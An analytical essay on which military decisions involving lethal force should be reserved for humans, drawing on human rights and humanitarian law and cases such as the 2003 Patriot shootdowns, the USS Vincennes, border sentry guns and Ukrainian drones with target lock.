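# Which military decisions should be reserved for humans to protect life and bodily integrity

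## What it means to reserve a military decision for humans

Armed forces use software and robotic weapons at most stages of a military operation, from planning troop movements to steering a missile in the last seconds of its flight. Many governments say that humans must keep control over critical military decisions, but few specify which decisions those are. Germany's defence ministry, for example, uses the phrase "critical decisions" without defining it. The lack of a definition matters most where a decision can kill or injure someone.

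A commander may be ordered to clear enemy air defences out of a valley. Before any weapon fires, someone decides which radars and launchers to attack, with what weapons and when, and how much danger to the nearby village is tolerable. During the attack, a person or a machine decides whether the shape on the screen is a launcher or a milk lorry, and whether to call off the missile if a bus turns onto the road. Afterwards, there are decisions about how to hold prisoners and in what order to treat the wounded. Any of these decisions can lead to someone's death, and the question is which of them a machine may make alone.

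Machines already play a part in several military decisions. In *To Use AI or Not to Use AI?*, the international lawyer Yuval Shany (2024) lists among American systems a missile that identifies and attacks enemy air defences, a naval system that automatically intercepts incoming missiles, and Project Maven, image-analysis software meant to identify targets. A machine "decides" in such cases only in the sense that its output determines what happens without anyone intervening.

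### Approval, veto and limits set in advance

A reserved decision is one that a rule or moral principle requires a human to make, regardless of what a machine could do. A commander who keeps software from picking out launchers only because it mistakes too many lorries for them has not reserved the decision in this sense, because the objection lapses once the software improves.

Many common objections to military AI are of this kind, and Shany thinks they will weaken. He thinks AI should be compared with real soldiers, who get tired and frightened and rely on hunches, and he expects machines to eventually make faster and more accurate decisions about the use of force. An argument for reserving a decision for humans has to hold even if that happens.

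The opposite of reserving a decision for humans is full autonomy, in which a machine carries out a decision without a human approving that particular one. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. A decision-support system only proposes targets or courses of action for a human to approve.

An officer can control a partly automated attack in several ways. She can approve an individual attack. The software proposes a target, such as a truck, she looks at it, and the weapon fires only if she presses a key. She can also supervise a weapon that fires unless she stops it. Or she can set the area, hours and kinds of target in advance, then switch the weapon on and leave it. These arrangements roughly match what specialists call having a human "in", "on" and "out of" the loop, respectively.

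They match only roughly because the line between supervising a weapon and having no control over it is blurred. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry on autonomous weapons, gives the example of a sentry gun that fires at anything moving inside a set area. The commander can switch it off at any time, which looks like supervision, but the entry classes the gun as out of the loop because it both selects and engages its targets. The entry adds that a human's ability to monitor and react to such systems is far below the machine's own. On the definition of full autonomy above, the gun counts as fully autonomous even with the off switch, because an officer who watches without intervening has not approved anything.

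Limits set in advance also make it hard to count decisions. Suppose the commander switches the sentry gun on at dusk and by dawn it has shot four people. This could count as one decision, to switch the gun on, or as five, if each shooting is a separate decision. If a rule reserves "the decision to use force" for humans, a lawyer can argue that the commander complied by making that decision at dusk. But a rule that reserves the decision to shoot each person was broken, because no human made those decisions. Two governments can therefore sign the same sentence about human control and mean different things by it.

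Shany argues that human control can be merely nominal even when a human has the last word. He points to the combined effect of "automation bias", the tendency to go along with what a computer proposes, and "black box" software, whose reasons the operator cannot inspect. So a rule that reserves a decision for humans also has to specify what the human must know, and have time to do, before approving it.

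### Life and bodily integrity in human rights law

The right to life is the obvious place to look for a reserved decision. Article 6 of the *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* (1966), the main United Nations treaty in this field, recognises that right in every human being and forbids arbitrary killing. Bodily integrity, the interest in not suffering injury or physical interference, has no article of its own but is protected by Article 7, which bans torture and cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment, and by the right to security of person in Article 9. Article 4 allows states to derogate from, or suspend, parts of the treaty in an emergency that threatens the life of the nation. It rules this out for Articles 6 and 7 but not for Article 9, so the treaty protects people more firmly against killing and torture than against lesser injury.

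Most of the argument depends on what "arbitrary" means in Article 6. The UN Human Rights Committee, the body of experts that monitors the treaty, interpreted the word in its 2018 *General comment No. 36*, which carries weight but does not bind states as the treaty does. On the committee's reading, a killing can be arbitrary even where domestic law allows it, if it is unjust, unpredictable, unnecessary or disproportionate. Outside armed conflict, a state may take life intentionally only where this is strictly necessary to protect life from an imminent threat. The committee also applies Article 6 to unintended deaths that the state could have foreseen and prevented. A government could therefore hardly escape Article 6 by arguing that its software chose the victim.

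In paragraph 65 of the comment, the committee describes autonomous weapon systems as "lacking in human compassion and judgment" and sees difficult questions about legal responsibility for their use. It concludes that states should not develop them and put them into operation, in war or in peace, until someone has shown that their use conforms with Article 6 and other international law. Shany, who sat on the committee from 2013 to 2020, reads this as a moratorium and a demand for extra caution, but not a ban. He does not rule out that later systems with a good record and proper safeguards could meet this condition. If that reading is right, paragraph 65 puts the burden of proof on the state that wants the weapon but does not itself reserve any decision for humans.

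Compassion may lead a soldier to hold fire when the law would let him shoot. He may use non-lethal force against a child soldier, capture an enemy he could have killed, or let a beaten unit withdraw. Shany thinks the committee, in mentioning compassion, reads some of this restraint into the right to life. He also reports the reply that soldiers kill out of fear, anger and revenge too, and that engineers could program a weapon never to use lethal force on a child. The argument from compassion may therefore also depend on how well weapons perform compared with soldiers.

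The dignity objection to autonomous weapons does not depend on how well they perform. Human Rights Watch (2025), a campaigning organisation, objects that these weapons dehumanise their targets because the algorithms reduce people to data points. If that is wrong in itself, it remains wrong however accurate the algorithm is, and the decision to kill a person is a candidate for reservation in the full sense. The question is whether being killed by a machine wrongs the victim in some way that being killed by a distant gunner does not. Existing practice makes this line hard to draw. Shany notes that armies already use torpedoes with limited human control, and have killed suspected militants based on "patterns of life" in surveillance data. One can conclude that the dignity objection rules out too much, or that some of those older practices were also wrong.

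The European Convention on Human Rights has stricter wording. Its Article 2 bars intentional killing, apart from court-ordered execution, and excuses a death only where the force was "no more than absolutely necessary" to defend someone from unlawful violence, make a lawful arrest, prevent an escape, or put down a riot or insurrection. Bombing enemy soldiers asleep in their barracks serves none of these purposes. Article 15 lets a state at war derogate from Article 2 for "deaths resulting from lawful acts of war", but it allows no derogation from Article 3, the ban on torture and inhuman or degrading treatment.

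States have hardly used the exception for deaths from lawful acts of war. No state had ever derogated for a military mission abroad, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2023). A Council of Europe text from 2022 records derogations by Armenia and Ukraine over their own conflicts, but neither derogation covered such deaths. Formally, then, European armies fight under a right to life that has no wartime exception in force.

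The European Court of Human Rights has dealt with this by reading the Convention together with international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in armed conflict. In *Case of Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia* (2025), it held that humanitarian law helps interpret the Convention but never displaces it entirely, and accepted that the two may sometimes conflict if a state has not derogated from the Convention. Part of the case concerned flight MH17, the airliner that a Russian-supplied missile brought down over eastern Ukraine in 2014, killing all 298 civilians on board. The court found first that the launch did not comply with humanitarian law, and then that Russia had violated Article 2.

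A human crew fired that missile, but the European Court of Human Rights still faulted Russia for failing to reduce the danger to civilian aircraft beforehand. The court examines how an operation was planned and controlled as well as the conduct of the person who fires, so having a human fire the weapon does not prove that a state has respected the right to life.

### What humanitarian law changes

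The law permits much deliberate killing in war. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which acts as guardian of humanitarian law, explains in *Frequently asked questions IHL and the escalating conflict in the Middle East* (2026) that parties to a conflict may attack combatants, meaning members of the armed forces other than medical and religious staff, and members of the armed wings of non-state groups. They need not show that a particular combatant posed a threat at the time. Combatants regain protection from attack when they are *hors de combat*, or out of the fight through surrender, wounds, sickness or capture.

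Three further rules govern every attack. Distinction requires the parties to tell combatants from civilians, and military objectives from civilian objects, and to attack only combatants and military objectives. A civilian loses protection only while taking a direct part in the fighting. Proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker expects it to cause civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The rule of precautions requires attackers to take feasible steps to verify the target, choose means that spare civilians, give warning, and cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that it would break the other rules. The duty to cancel is hard to meet when nobody is watching the weapon, unless the weapon itself can detect what has changed.

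These rules also help determine when a killing violates the right to life. According to the UN Human Rights Committee, lethal force that complies with humanitarian law is generally not arbitrary, while attacking civilians or failing to take precautions also breaches Article 6. In the MH17 case, the Human Rights Law Centre, an outside intervener, proposed a similar list to the European Court of Human Rights. Under that list, deaths from attacks on civilians, disproportionate attacks, or attacks on soldiers *hors de combat* would violate Article 2, but killing combatants during hostilities would in principle not. The judges did not adopt the list as their own, but it is a reasonable summary of the law, and no entry on it depends on whether a human or a machine made the decision.

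The right to life does not by itself imply that humans must make every lethal decision. If an army may lawfully kill an enemy gunner, the gunner's right to life does not determine who or what may make the decision to kill. An argument for reserving that decision for humans needs another premise, either about how the law requires an attacker to decide or about what morality demands beyond the law.

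The ICRC argues that the obligations of humanitarian law bind humans, so the assessments of distinction, proportionality and precautions "cannot be outsourced to machines". Commanders may use software to estimate a blast radius or likely civilian harm, provided they treat the result as information and make the legal assessment themselves. This does not settle when they must make it. A commander might make one assessment covering a whole valley for a whole night, find no civilians there, and switch the weapon on. The ICRC's statement that targeting requires an individual assessment "in each and every case" counts against this practice, though a defender could reply that a "case" is a whole operation rather than a single shot.

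### Five tests for a critical decision

Proposals for which military decisions to reserve for humans rely on different features of a decision. Five tests cover most of these proposals. The tests' names are labels for comparison and have no legal standing.

- The *function test*: a decision is critical if it belongs to certain steps, such as selecting and attacking a target. Diplomats in Geneva know these steps as a weapon's critical functions, and some texts add identifying the target.
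- The *interest test*: a decision is critical if it puts someone's life or bodily integrity at risk. It stays closest to human rights law and reaches beyond weapons, to the treatment of prisoners and the wounded.
- The *target test*: a decision is critical if a person is the intended target. In 2021 the ICRC proposed a ban on autonomous weapon systems that apply force against persons; Shany stresses that it did so mainly on ethical grounds and as a proposal for new law.
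- The *judgement test*: a decision is critical if it needs a weighing of values that law or morality assigns to a human. Proportionality is the standard example, because it sets civilian lives against military advantage and the two have no common unit.
- The *scale test*: a decision is critical if its harm could be very large or could not be undone. The UN Human Rights Committee reasons in this way when it condemns weapons of mass destruction for destroying life "on a catastrophic scale".

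An example shows how they differ. The commander in the valley sends a drone against a truck that carries an air-defence radar, with three soldiers working inside. The truck stands on a bare ridge, far from the village. The drone circles, picks up the radar's signal and dives without human approval. Humanitarian law permits the attack because the radar is a military objective and its crew are combatants.

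The decision is critical under the function test because the drone both selected and attacked the truck. It is also critical under the interest test because three people will probably die. Shany likewise observes that weapons programmed to attack radar stations can kill people although their targets are objects. The decision is not critical under the target test, because the target is a radar and the crew's deaths, however predictable, are not the aim of the attack. Someone may object that a commander who knows the truck has a crew can hardly call their deaths incidental, and the test does need a definition of "intended" that covers crewed vehicles.

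The answer the judgement test gives depends on the situation. On the bare ridge there is little to weigh, because proportionality counts harm to civilians and not to enemy soldiers. If there is a shepherd's hut beside the truck, the commander has to weigh a family's lives against the value of destroying one radar. If a soldier climbs out with his hands up, somebody has to recognise that he is surrendering, and a drone that follows a radio signal cannot do that.

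Under the scale test, whether the decision is critical depends on which half of the definition one applies. Three deaths are few by the standards of war, so the decision is not critical by size. But death is irreversible, and if irreversibility alone is enough, every decision to kill is critical and the scale test gives the same result as the interest test for lethal decisions. Supporters of the scale test presumably mean harm that a whole society could not reverse.

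Others reject the search for such a test. They argue that no kind of decision is critical in every context, and that the right amount of human involvement varies with the weapon, the place and the task. The group of government experts that discusses autonomous weapons in Geneva gave this view diplomatic backing in 2019, when it adopted the principle (reproduced by Shany) that the quality and extent of human involvement should depend on factors including the operational context and the weapon's characteristics. The current phrase in those talks is "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

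The radar truck example gives this view some support, since a hut or a raised pair of hands changed what seemed to need a human. But the view is hard to apply in practice. A commander who asks which decisions to keep is told that it depends on the context, and someone must still judge, before the drone takes off, what kind of context the valley is and whether it will stay that way until morning. Either a machine may make that judgement too, in which case no decision is reserved for humans, or there is one kind of decision that always belongs to a human after all.

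## Shooting down incoming missiles and aircraft

Armed forces have let machines decide whether to fire at something flying towards them more readily than they have handed over any other lethal decision. Defenders of the practice argue that a human would react too slowly, that the target is a missile rather than a person, and that a human made the real decision earlier by switching the system on and setting its limits. The argument about speed is sometimes decisive, but the other two need more care.

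### How Phalanx and Patriot fire

Warships carry Phalanx, a rapid-firing 20-millimetre gun with its own radars, as a last defence against incoming missiles. One radar searches the sky around the ship. When it detects an object, the computer checks whether the object is approaching, could hit the ship, and is moving at a speed within set limits. If all three are true, another radar tracks the object, the gun turns and fires, and the computer follows both the target and the bullets to correct the aim. When the threat has gone, the system returns to searching.

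In automatic mode, Phalanx searches for targets, tracks them and fires without any action by the crew. The crew choose the mode and the settings, and they can order the gun to hold fire. In manual mode, the computer still searches and tracks, but the gun fires only when an operator presses a button. Phalanx identifies targets by how they move and does not check whether an aircraft is friendly, so anything that flies like a missile is a possible target.

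Patriot is a land-based system with a radar, a control station and several missile launchers. It can engage aircraft, drones, and ballistic and cruise missiles, according to *Patriot*, a guide by the think tank CSIS. The radar detects an object and the computer classifies it, mainly by its flight path. The system also sends out a coded radio signal ("identification friend or foe", or IFF), which friendly aircraft answer automatically. The operators then see the object as a symbol on a screen and are supposed to add what the computer does not know, such as where friendly aircraft are flying.

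In *Patriot Wars*, the engineering psychologist John Hawley (2017) explains how a Patriot battery's mode determines the operator's role. An operator must authorise firing in semi-automatic mode, while in automatic mode the battery fires unless an operator stops it. An operator can also abort the interceptor in flight. The automatic mode is full autonomy in the sense used here, although the US directive on autonomous weapons exempts some supervised defences of this kind from senior review.

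Hawley, who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, traces its automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where the sky is crowded and mistakes are more likely, so the Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraqi Scud missiles came in too fast for operators to handle each step themselves. Hawley thinks the Army came out of that war trusting the automatic mode far too much.

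### What can be done in 22 seconds

Suppose a missile flies at 680 metres a second, about twice the speed of sound, and a ship's radar detects it 15 kilometres away. It will arrive in about 22 seconds. If the computer takes three seconds to establish a track and an officer takes another ten to look at the screen and approve a shot, the missile will be about six kilometres away and the ship will have nine seconds left.

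The officer may have time to launch one interceptor. If it misses, the gun is the only defence left. The missile crosses the gun's useful range of roughly 1.5 kilometres in about two seconds, which is too little time for anyone to consider whether to fire. If four missiles arrive together and the officer needs ten seconds for each, she needs 40 seconds but has only 22.

In such an attack, people on the ship would die if a human had to approve each shot. But this justifies dropping the requirement only in engagements like this one, not for every use of the weapon. A propeller-driven attack drone flying at 50 metres a second needs five minutes to cover the same 15 kilometres. That gives a person plenty of time to check a single drone, and time would run short only if a large number attacked at once.

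The machine can misclassify a target even when there is too little time for a human to make the decision. An operator with a veto would have to notice the error within seconds, after hours in which nothing happened. An American general described the problem to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley concluded that people are very poor at this kind of supervision.

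### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq. Shortly before midnight GMT on 22 March 2003, a Patriot missile hit a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing the pilot and navigator. The computer had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the symbol on the screen showed it coming straight at the battery.

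The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry, which found many causes. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and a Tornado losing height fit them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have matched the known Iraqi threat. The jet's IFF had a fault that its crew did not know about. The battery could still have used a simpler, unencrypted IFF code, but nobody had loaded it. Much of the battery's communications equipment was in transit from the United States, so its crew had a poor picture of the airspace.

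They had about one minute to decide. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed, but the Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system. According to the British account, the crew launched the missile, so a human made the decision but relied on the computer's wrong label. US Central Command, or CENTCOM, which ran the war, found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), and nobody was disciplined.

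On 2 April a Patriot battery near Karbala killed Lieutenant Nathan White, the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. Accounts of the error differ. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), CENTCOM found that two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile, and that each one's report made the other two more confident. According to Hawley, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track, and the interceptor's seeker found White's aircraft when it searched for that missile.

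According to Hawley, commanders wanted a second look before any shot after the loss of the Tornado, so they kept the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. Nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. When the false track appeared, the officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant them to prepare, but because the batteries were in automatic mode, the order amounted to a command to fire. In a summary quoted in NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, CENTCOM says only that soldiers broke the procedures for obtaining launch status. White saw the launches and tried to evade, but he had less than ten seconds.

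The Air Force then took away the Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence, which came close to reserving the decision for a human outside the battery. Hawley points out that units often have too little time to ask permission to fire at a ballistic missile, so the order largely removed Patriot from the war. Luckily, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles.

Other changes came more slowly. The British recommended that controllers check every aircraft's IFF after take-off, and that a cockpit warning cover every way the IFF could fail. The US Army added further checks before launch and taught operators to question the computer's classifications. But in 2013 DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office, still found the training inadequate for complex engagements.

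The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, thought Patriot's "largely automatic" operating protocol was wrong for the war in Iraq. Such a protocol suits a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq, Patriot faced nine enemy ballistic missiles amid some 41,000 friendly flights. The panel recommended giving operators more control.

Those figures also show why a low error rate can mislead. Two aircraft were lost in 41,000 flights, or about one in 20,000. Yet friendly aircraft made up 18 per cent of Patriot's engagements, by the U.S. Army Research Laboratory's count, because so few of the things in the sky were hostile. A commander who knows only that the software is 99.99 per cent accurate cannot tell how likely it is that the next thing it fires at will be a friendly aircraft.

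### Human error on the USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner bound for Dubai, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when its crew reported the airliner as an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards them. The captain approved the launch of two missiles.

The ship's computers had largely correct data. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) established from the ship's recordings that the aircraft was climbing steadily in a civilian air corridor and transmitting a civilian code. Crew members on the ship, who were under stress and expected an attack, misread this data. The airliner's crew had not answered the ship's radio warnings, which seemed to confirm the mistake.

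We can't work out an error rate for machines from the Tornado or for people from Flight 655, since we know about these cases only because they went wrong. We would also need to know how often an automatic system correctly ignored an airliner and how often an operator rightly held fire. It is also unclear whether more automation would have saved Flight 655. That depends on whether the programmers would have told the computer to give more weight to a climb and a civilian code or to an unanswered warning.

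Both shootdowns show that human approval can fail to protect people, whether the machine's information is good or bad. The crew that shot down the Tornado had little to go on besides the computer's label, while the crew of the Vincennes had better information but did not use it. These failures are reasons to improve training, displays and communications, but not to reserve the decision for humans regardless of what a machine could do.

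### Drones and friendly jets

A more recent case separates the lack of time from the other causes. On 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that was returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman. Both crew members ejected and survived. A missile aimed at another returning jet missed it by about 100 feet, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025). The two airmen had been looking for an attack drone and at first thought the cruiser was firing at it.

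The shootdown was partly due to a familiar problem, a malfunctioning IFF. The watch that had just come on duty did not know about the malfunction, The Washington Times (2025) reported, but should have recognized from other information that the jets were friendly. Reaction time explains very little. The Navy's investigators concluded, in a passage that Task & Purpose quotes, that watchstanders across the carrier group had both the information and the time to prevent the shootdown. Even after someone said "Stop shooting at us" over the radio, the officer in charge of the watch gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes, according to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

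Situations like this have become common because drones, missiles and friendly aircraft now often share the same sky. In June 2025 American and Qatari Patriot batteries defended Al Udeid air base in Qatar against Iranian ballistic missiles (CENTCOM, *U.S. and Qatari Forces Successfully Defend Against Iranian Ballistic Missile Attack*, 2025). In March 2026 CENTCOM reported that three American F-15s were involved in a friendly-fire incident in Kuwait and that their pilots were safe. In June 2026, according to CENTCOM (2026), American forces shot down four Iranian attack drones heading for the Strait of Hormuz, and Iran fired seven ballistic missiles towards Kuwait and Bahrain a few hours later.

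The operator of an air defense battery may face slow drones and fast missiles within hours of each other, while friendly jets fly in and out of the area. Setting the battery for the missiles puts those jets at risk.

### The people aboard and below

The Patriot crews of 2003 believed they were firing at missiles and did not mean to kill anyone, so their decisions are not critical under the target test, although three airmen died. Even if a computer's category is limited to objects, something it puts in that category can have people in it. During a 1996 exercise, a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx was firing at a target when it shot down the American aircraft towing the target. Both crew members ejected safely.

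A shot at the right target can also hurt people, because debris may fall on them. The Defense Science Board mentions that in 2003 the coalition wanted to hit Iraqi missiles at high altitude because it feared they carried chemical warheads. The height of an interception helps determine what lands on the people below, so the choice of where to intercept affects their safety.

Under the interest test, these decisions are critical because they put lives at risk. Holding fire also puts lives at risk, since a frigate may have 200 people on board and a missile that gets through can kill many of them. The test can therefore be used to establish that the decision is serious, but not to determine who or what should make it.

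Humanitarian law treats a defensive shot at the enemy as an attack, so operators must take feasible steps to verify the target. They can do much less in 22 seconds than in a minute, but airline routes can be checked and IFF codes loaded days beforehand. The rules on distinction and proportionality protect civilians, such as the passengers of Flight 655, but do little for a country's own pilots. The right to life is a better basis for protecting those pilots because it also covers foreseeable accidents.

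### Deciding in advance

*Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) calls a decision moral if it affects human values such as physical integrity. It proposes a definition of human control under which humans must make all moral decisions, but machines may carry out those that humans have already made. Under this definition, a captain's choice to switch Phalanx to automatic can count as the human decision, even if nobody approves the shots it later fires.

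In their view, a guided torpedo only carries out the decision of the crew that launched it. It is less clear whether this is true of a naval mine that explodes when it recognises the sound of a certain kind of ship, or of an unmanned boat instructed to neutralise whatever it classifies as a threat. They see a spectrum with no sharp boundary, and leave it to experts to judge how much freedom the machine has in interpreting its orders.

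Phalanx seems closer to the mine because its checks on speed and direction are fixed, while the Patriots of 2003 were closer to the boat. Humans had decided to shoot down anti-radiation missiles, but the Patriots' criteria were loose enough to include anything descending toward an airfield, which no human had decided to shoot down.

The ethicist Nathan Wood (2026) goes further in defending advance control, arguing that a weapon nobody can supervise or recall may still be under meaningful human control if its user has limited where, when and at what it can fire. His example is an anti-tank weapon that cannot tell a tank from a bulldozer. A responsible commander would keep it away from farmland, or use it at night when the farmers are at home. Wood adds that a rule requiring direct control over each attack would outlaw missile defences that have worked for decades.

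He is probably right about that rule. But he also requires users to know a system well enough to foresee what it will do, and the F/A-18 case shows how hard that is. The officer who ordered the launchers to ready either did not know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode. His order released the missiles, although neither he nor anyone else had decided to fire them, even in advance.

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Kate Devitt (2023) proposes a way to make advance decisions more deliberate. Before an autonomous system goes out of reach, a commander would sign an "advance control directive", modeled on the advance care directive in which patients record what treatment they would want if they could no longer decide. It would describe the system and its weaknesses, the terrain and weather it is fit for, the permitted missions, the commander's attitude to risk, and who is responsible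 for what. Before signing it, the commander would rehearse with the system in simulations, with fast events slowed down to allow time to think through each choice.

Writing such a document for Patriot might have forced someone to ask why the criteria covered missiles from all over the world, or what the crew should do without their communications equipment. But Devitt reports that advance care directives often fail to improve outcomes, because illness develops in ways that nobody foresaw, and warns that war is at least as unpredictable. The comparison is also imperfect because a patient decides about her own body, while a commander decides about the bodies of other people, such as White, who had not agreed to anything.

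Van Diggelen and colleagues note that people who decide earlier have more time to think but know less about the situation. An advance decision can therefore stop counting if conditions change enough. One possible test is whether the person who set the limits would have reason to reconsider them if she were told how things now stand. She would have none if a missile came from the north-west rather than the north. But if a nearby carrier had started landing its jets, she would need to reconsider, and her earlier decision would no longer cover the next shot.

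Somebody or something has to notice the change, though. A computer can detect a lost data link or a failed IFF and drop back to a mode in which an operator must approve each shot, but it cannot detect every change. Flight 655 took off 27 minutes late, so even a careful list of expected airliners drawn up that morning would have been wrong about when to expect it.

Full autonomy therefore seems defensible against missiles that leave only seconds to respond, in airspace that the commander has good reason to think is free of friendly and civilian aircraft. Requiring human approval there would mean accepting deaths on the ship for an approval that nobody could properly give. Where the object might have a crew and there is a minute or more to look, a rule can reasonably require a human to approve the shot. The hard case is a missile attack in a sky full of friendly aircraft. Automatic fire may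 kill the commander's own pilots or an airliner's passengers, while waiting for approval may kill the people she is defending. Someone has to choose between those risks before the attack begins, when a human still has time to decide.

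## Firing at a person found by a sensor

Many people who would let a ship's gun shoot down missiles by itself would not let a gun on a border fence shoot people by itself. One difference is that a guard usually has more time to decide. A man walking at 1.4 metres a second needs about six minutes to cover 500 metres, so a guard who sees him on a camera can call out, ask a colleague and look again. Armies want machines that fire at people for reasons other than speed. They are short of guards and pilots, and an enemy can jam the radio link through which a pilot steers a drone.

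Someone or something must first establish that the warm shape on the screen is a person, that he is an enemy fighter and not a farmer, and that he is not wounded or trying to surrender. Even then, humanitarian law permits the shot but does not require it, so a soldier may still decide not to fire.

### Armed sentries in Korea and Israel

In 2006 the South Korean company Samsung Techwin presented the SGR-A1, a fixed machine gun for the Demilitarized Zone between the two Koreas. Its cameras detect and track a moving person by day or night, and its loudspeaker can broadcast a demand for a password. The South Korean army tested some in the zone in 2010.

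Accounts differ on whether the SGR-A1 can fire by itself. The magazine IEEE Spectrum reported in 2007 that the gun had an automatic mode, although a Samsung engineer said that a human should normally decide whether to fire. In 2010 a company spokesman told the newspaper Stars and Stripes that the guns could not fire automatically at what they detected. Both accounts could be true if the army received a version without the automatic mode. No public record shows an SGR-A1 shooting anyone.

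Descriptions of the gun also say it can recognise raised arms as a surrender, but nobody seems to have tested this in public. This ability matters because North Korean soldiers sometimes walk south across the zone to defect. A defector might put his hands up, but he might also run, or lie flat because his own side is shooting at him. According to some reports, the gun need not tell friend from foe, because the army treats anyone who crosses the line as an enemy. But a defector is an enemy soldier who is surrendering, and the law protects him once he makes that clear.

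The Israeli army has used remote-controlled machine guns in small towers along the fence around Gaza since about 2008. The state-owned company Rafael sells the system as Sentry Tech. Sensors and cameras alert a soldier in a control room to movement, and she looks at the picture, aims with a joystick and fires. The trade paper Defense News reported in 2007 that the army hoped eventually to let the system fire without her, but would keep a human in the loop at first. There is no public evidence that the army has since let the system fire by itself, so neither the Korean nor the Israeli gun is a confirmed case of full autonomy.

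Borders also raise a legal problem, because the person at the fence may not be part of any battle. In that case the stricter peacetime rule applies, which allows killing only in response to an imminent threat to life. Someone a heat sensor detects climbing a fence at night may be a smuggler or a teenager on a dare, and the sensor cannot show that he is about to kill anyone.

### Drones that lose their link

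In Ukraine, both sides jam the signals that connect drones to their pilots, often in the last seconds before impact. Many Ukrainian drones therefore have a function called target lock. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator and now an analyst for a Ukrainian drone regiment, described it in a Business Insider interview relayed by UNIAN, a Ukrainian news agency. The pilot chooses and marks a target on the video. Software then keeps the target in view and corrects the drone's course, so that the drone can continue if the link fails. The link can also fail without jamming. The Hornet, a mid-range attack drone, connects to its pilot through a Starlink satellite terminal and can lose the satellite in a steep dive. Soldiers can add target lock to other drones with a module called the TFL-1, according to the Spanish edition of HuffPost.

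With target lock, the pilot has approved an attack on that target, so the weapon is not fully autonomous. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) likewise excludes weapons that only lock on to a target defined beforehand from its definition of an autonomous weapon.

If the link fails after the pilot marks a target and the drone continues on its own, he can no longer call off the attack. Suppose the drone is 600 metres from a soldier when the pilot marks him, and the link fails at once. At 30 metres a second, the drone needs another 20 seconds to reach the soldier, who may drop his rifle and raise his hands in that time. An artillery shell can spend as long in the air, and nobody can recall it either. Unlike a shell, though, the drone may lose sight of the soldier behind a wall and pick up a different man on the other side, whom no human has approved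 as a target.

Some drones also search for a target themselves. UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* quotes an expert who said that an operator can guide a drone to an area, where it looks for and identifies the target even without contact with the operator. This is full autonomy, since the operator has approved only an area and a kind of target. He warned that a drone sent 200 kilometres on its own might go wrong on the way and endanger friendly forces or civilians. He was describing what such drones can do, so his account is weaker evidence than a documented strike.

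Official statements are often hard to interpret. Ukraine's defence ministry says that the LITAVR drone "identifies the target" and steers itself until it hits. UNIAN quotes this without saying who chose the target, while HuffPost takes it to mean a target the operator has already selected. A Radio Svoboda report by Martyshchenko and a colleague is headlined "Found, struck. Now without an operator" and quotes praise for software that spots a target a kilometre away when the pilot may not see it. If the pilot then confirms the target, the headline is wrong, because an operator is still involved.

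The best-known Ukrainian example is Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, when drones hidden in lorries attacked Russian air bases. The targets were parked aircraft, not people, and Ukraine said it hit 41 of them. It also said that drones that lost their signal used AI to continue along a planned route, and that their warheads armed automatically when they detected a target.

Most claims about the Russian side come from its enemies. Ukrainian military intelligence says that a Russian drone, the V2U, finds and selects its own targets. McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, mentions the V2U as a reported case and describes a strike in November 2025 that a drone completed despite a disrupted link. She also cites a strike on a petrol station in July 2026 that killed three civilians. Investigators would need the drone's records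 or usable wreckage to tell whether a pilot or a program picked the station, because the death toll alone doesn't show this. McAuliffe found no reliable numbers on autonomous attacks.

Ukraine's stated principle is to keep a human in the loop, and pilots still fly most drones, according to Cyprus Mail's *Ukraine's defence AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare* (2026). Danylo Tsvok, the head of the defence ministry's AI centre, nevertheless expects that AI could one day become faster than the humans who approve its proposals, who would then slow decisions down. There is good evidence of drones finishing attacks that a human has chosen, but still little evidence of drones finding and killing people without a human selecting the target, although the technical step between the two is small.

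### The Red Cross proposals

The ICRC first objected to autonomous weapons against people mainly on ethical grounds. In 2018 it named three concerns, quoted in the notes to the ICRC (2021) position paper: the loss of human agency, the spreading of moral responsibility and the loss of dignity. It thought they might together rule out such weapons. In May 2021 the ICRC turned these concerns into a proposal for new treaty law. States would ban autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those "designed or used to apply force against persons". They would limit the targets of all other autonomous weapons, how long and over what area they operate, and the situations in which armies use them. A human would also have to be able to step in and switch them off.

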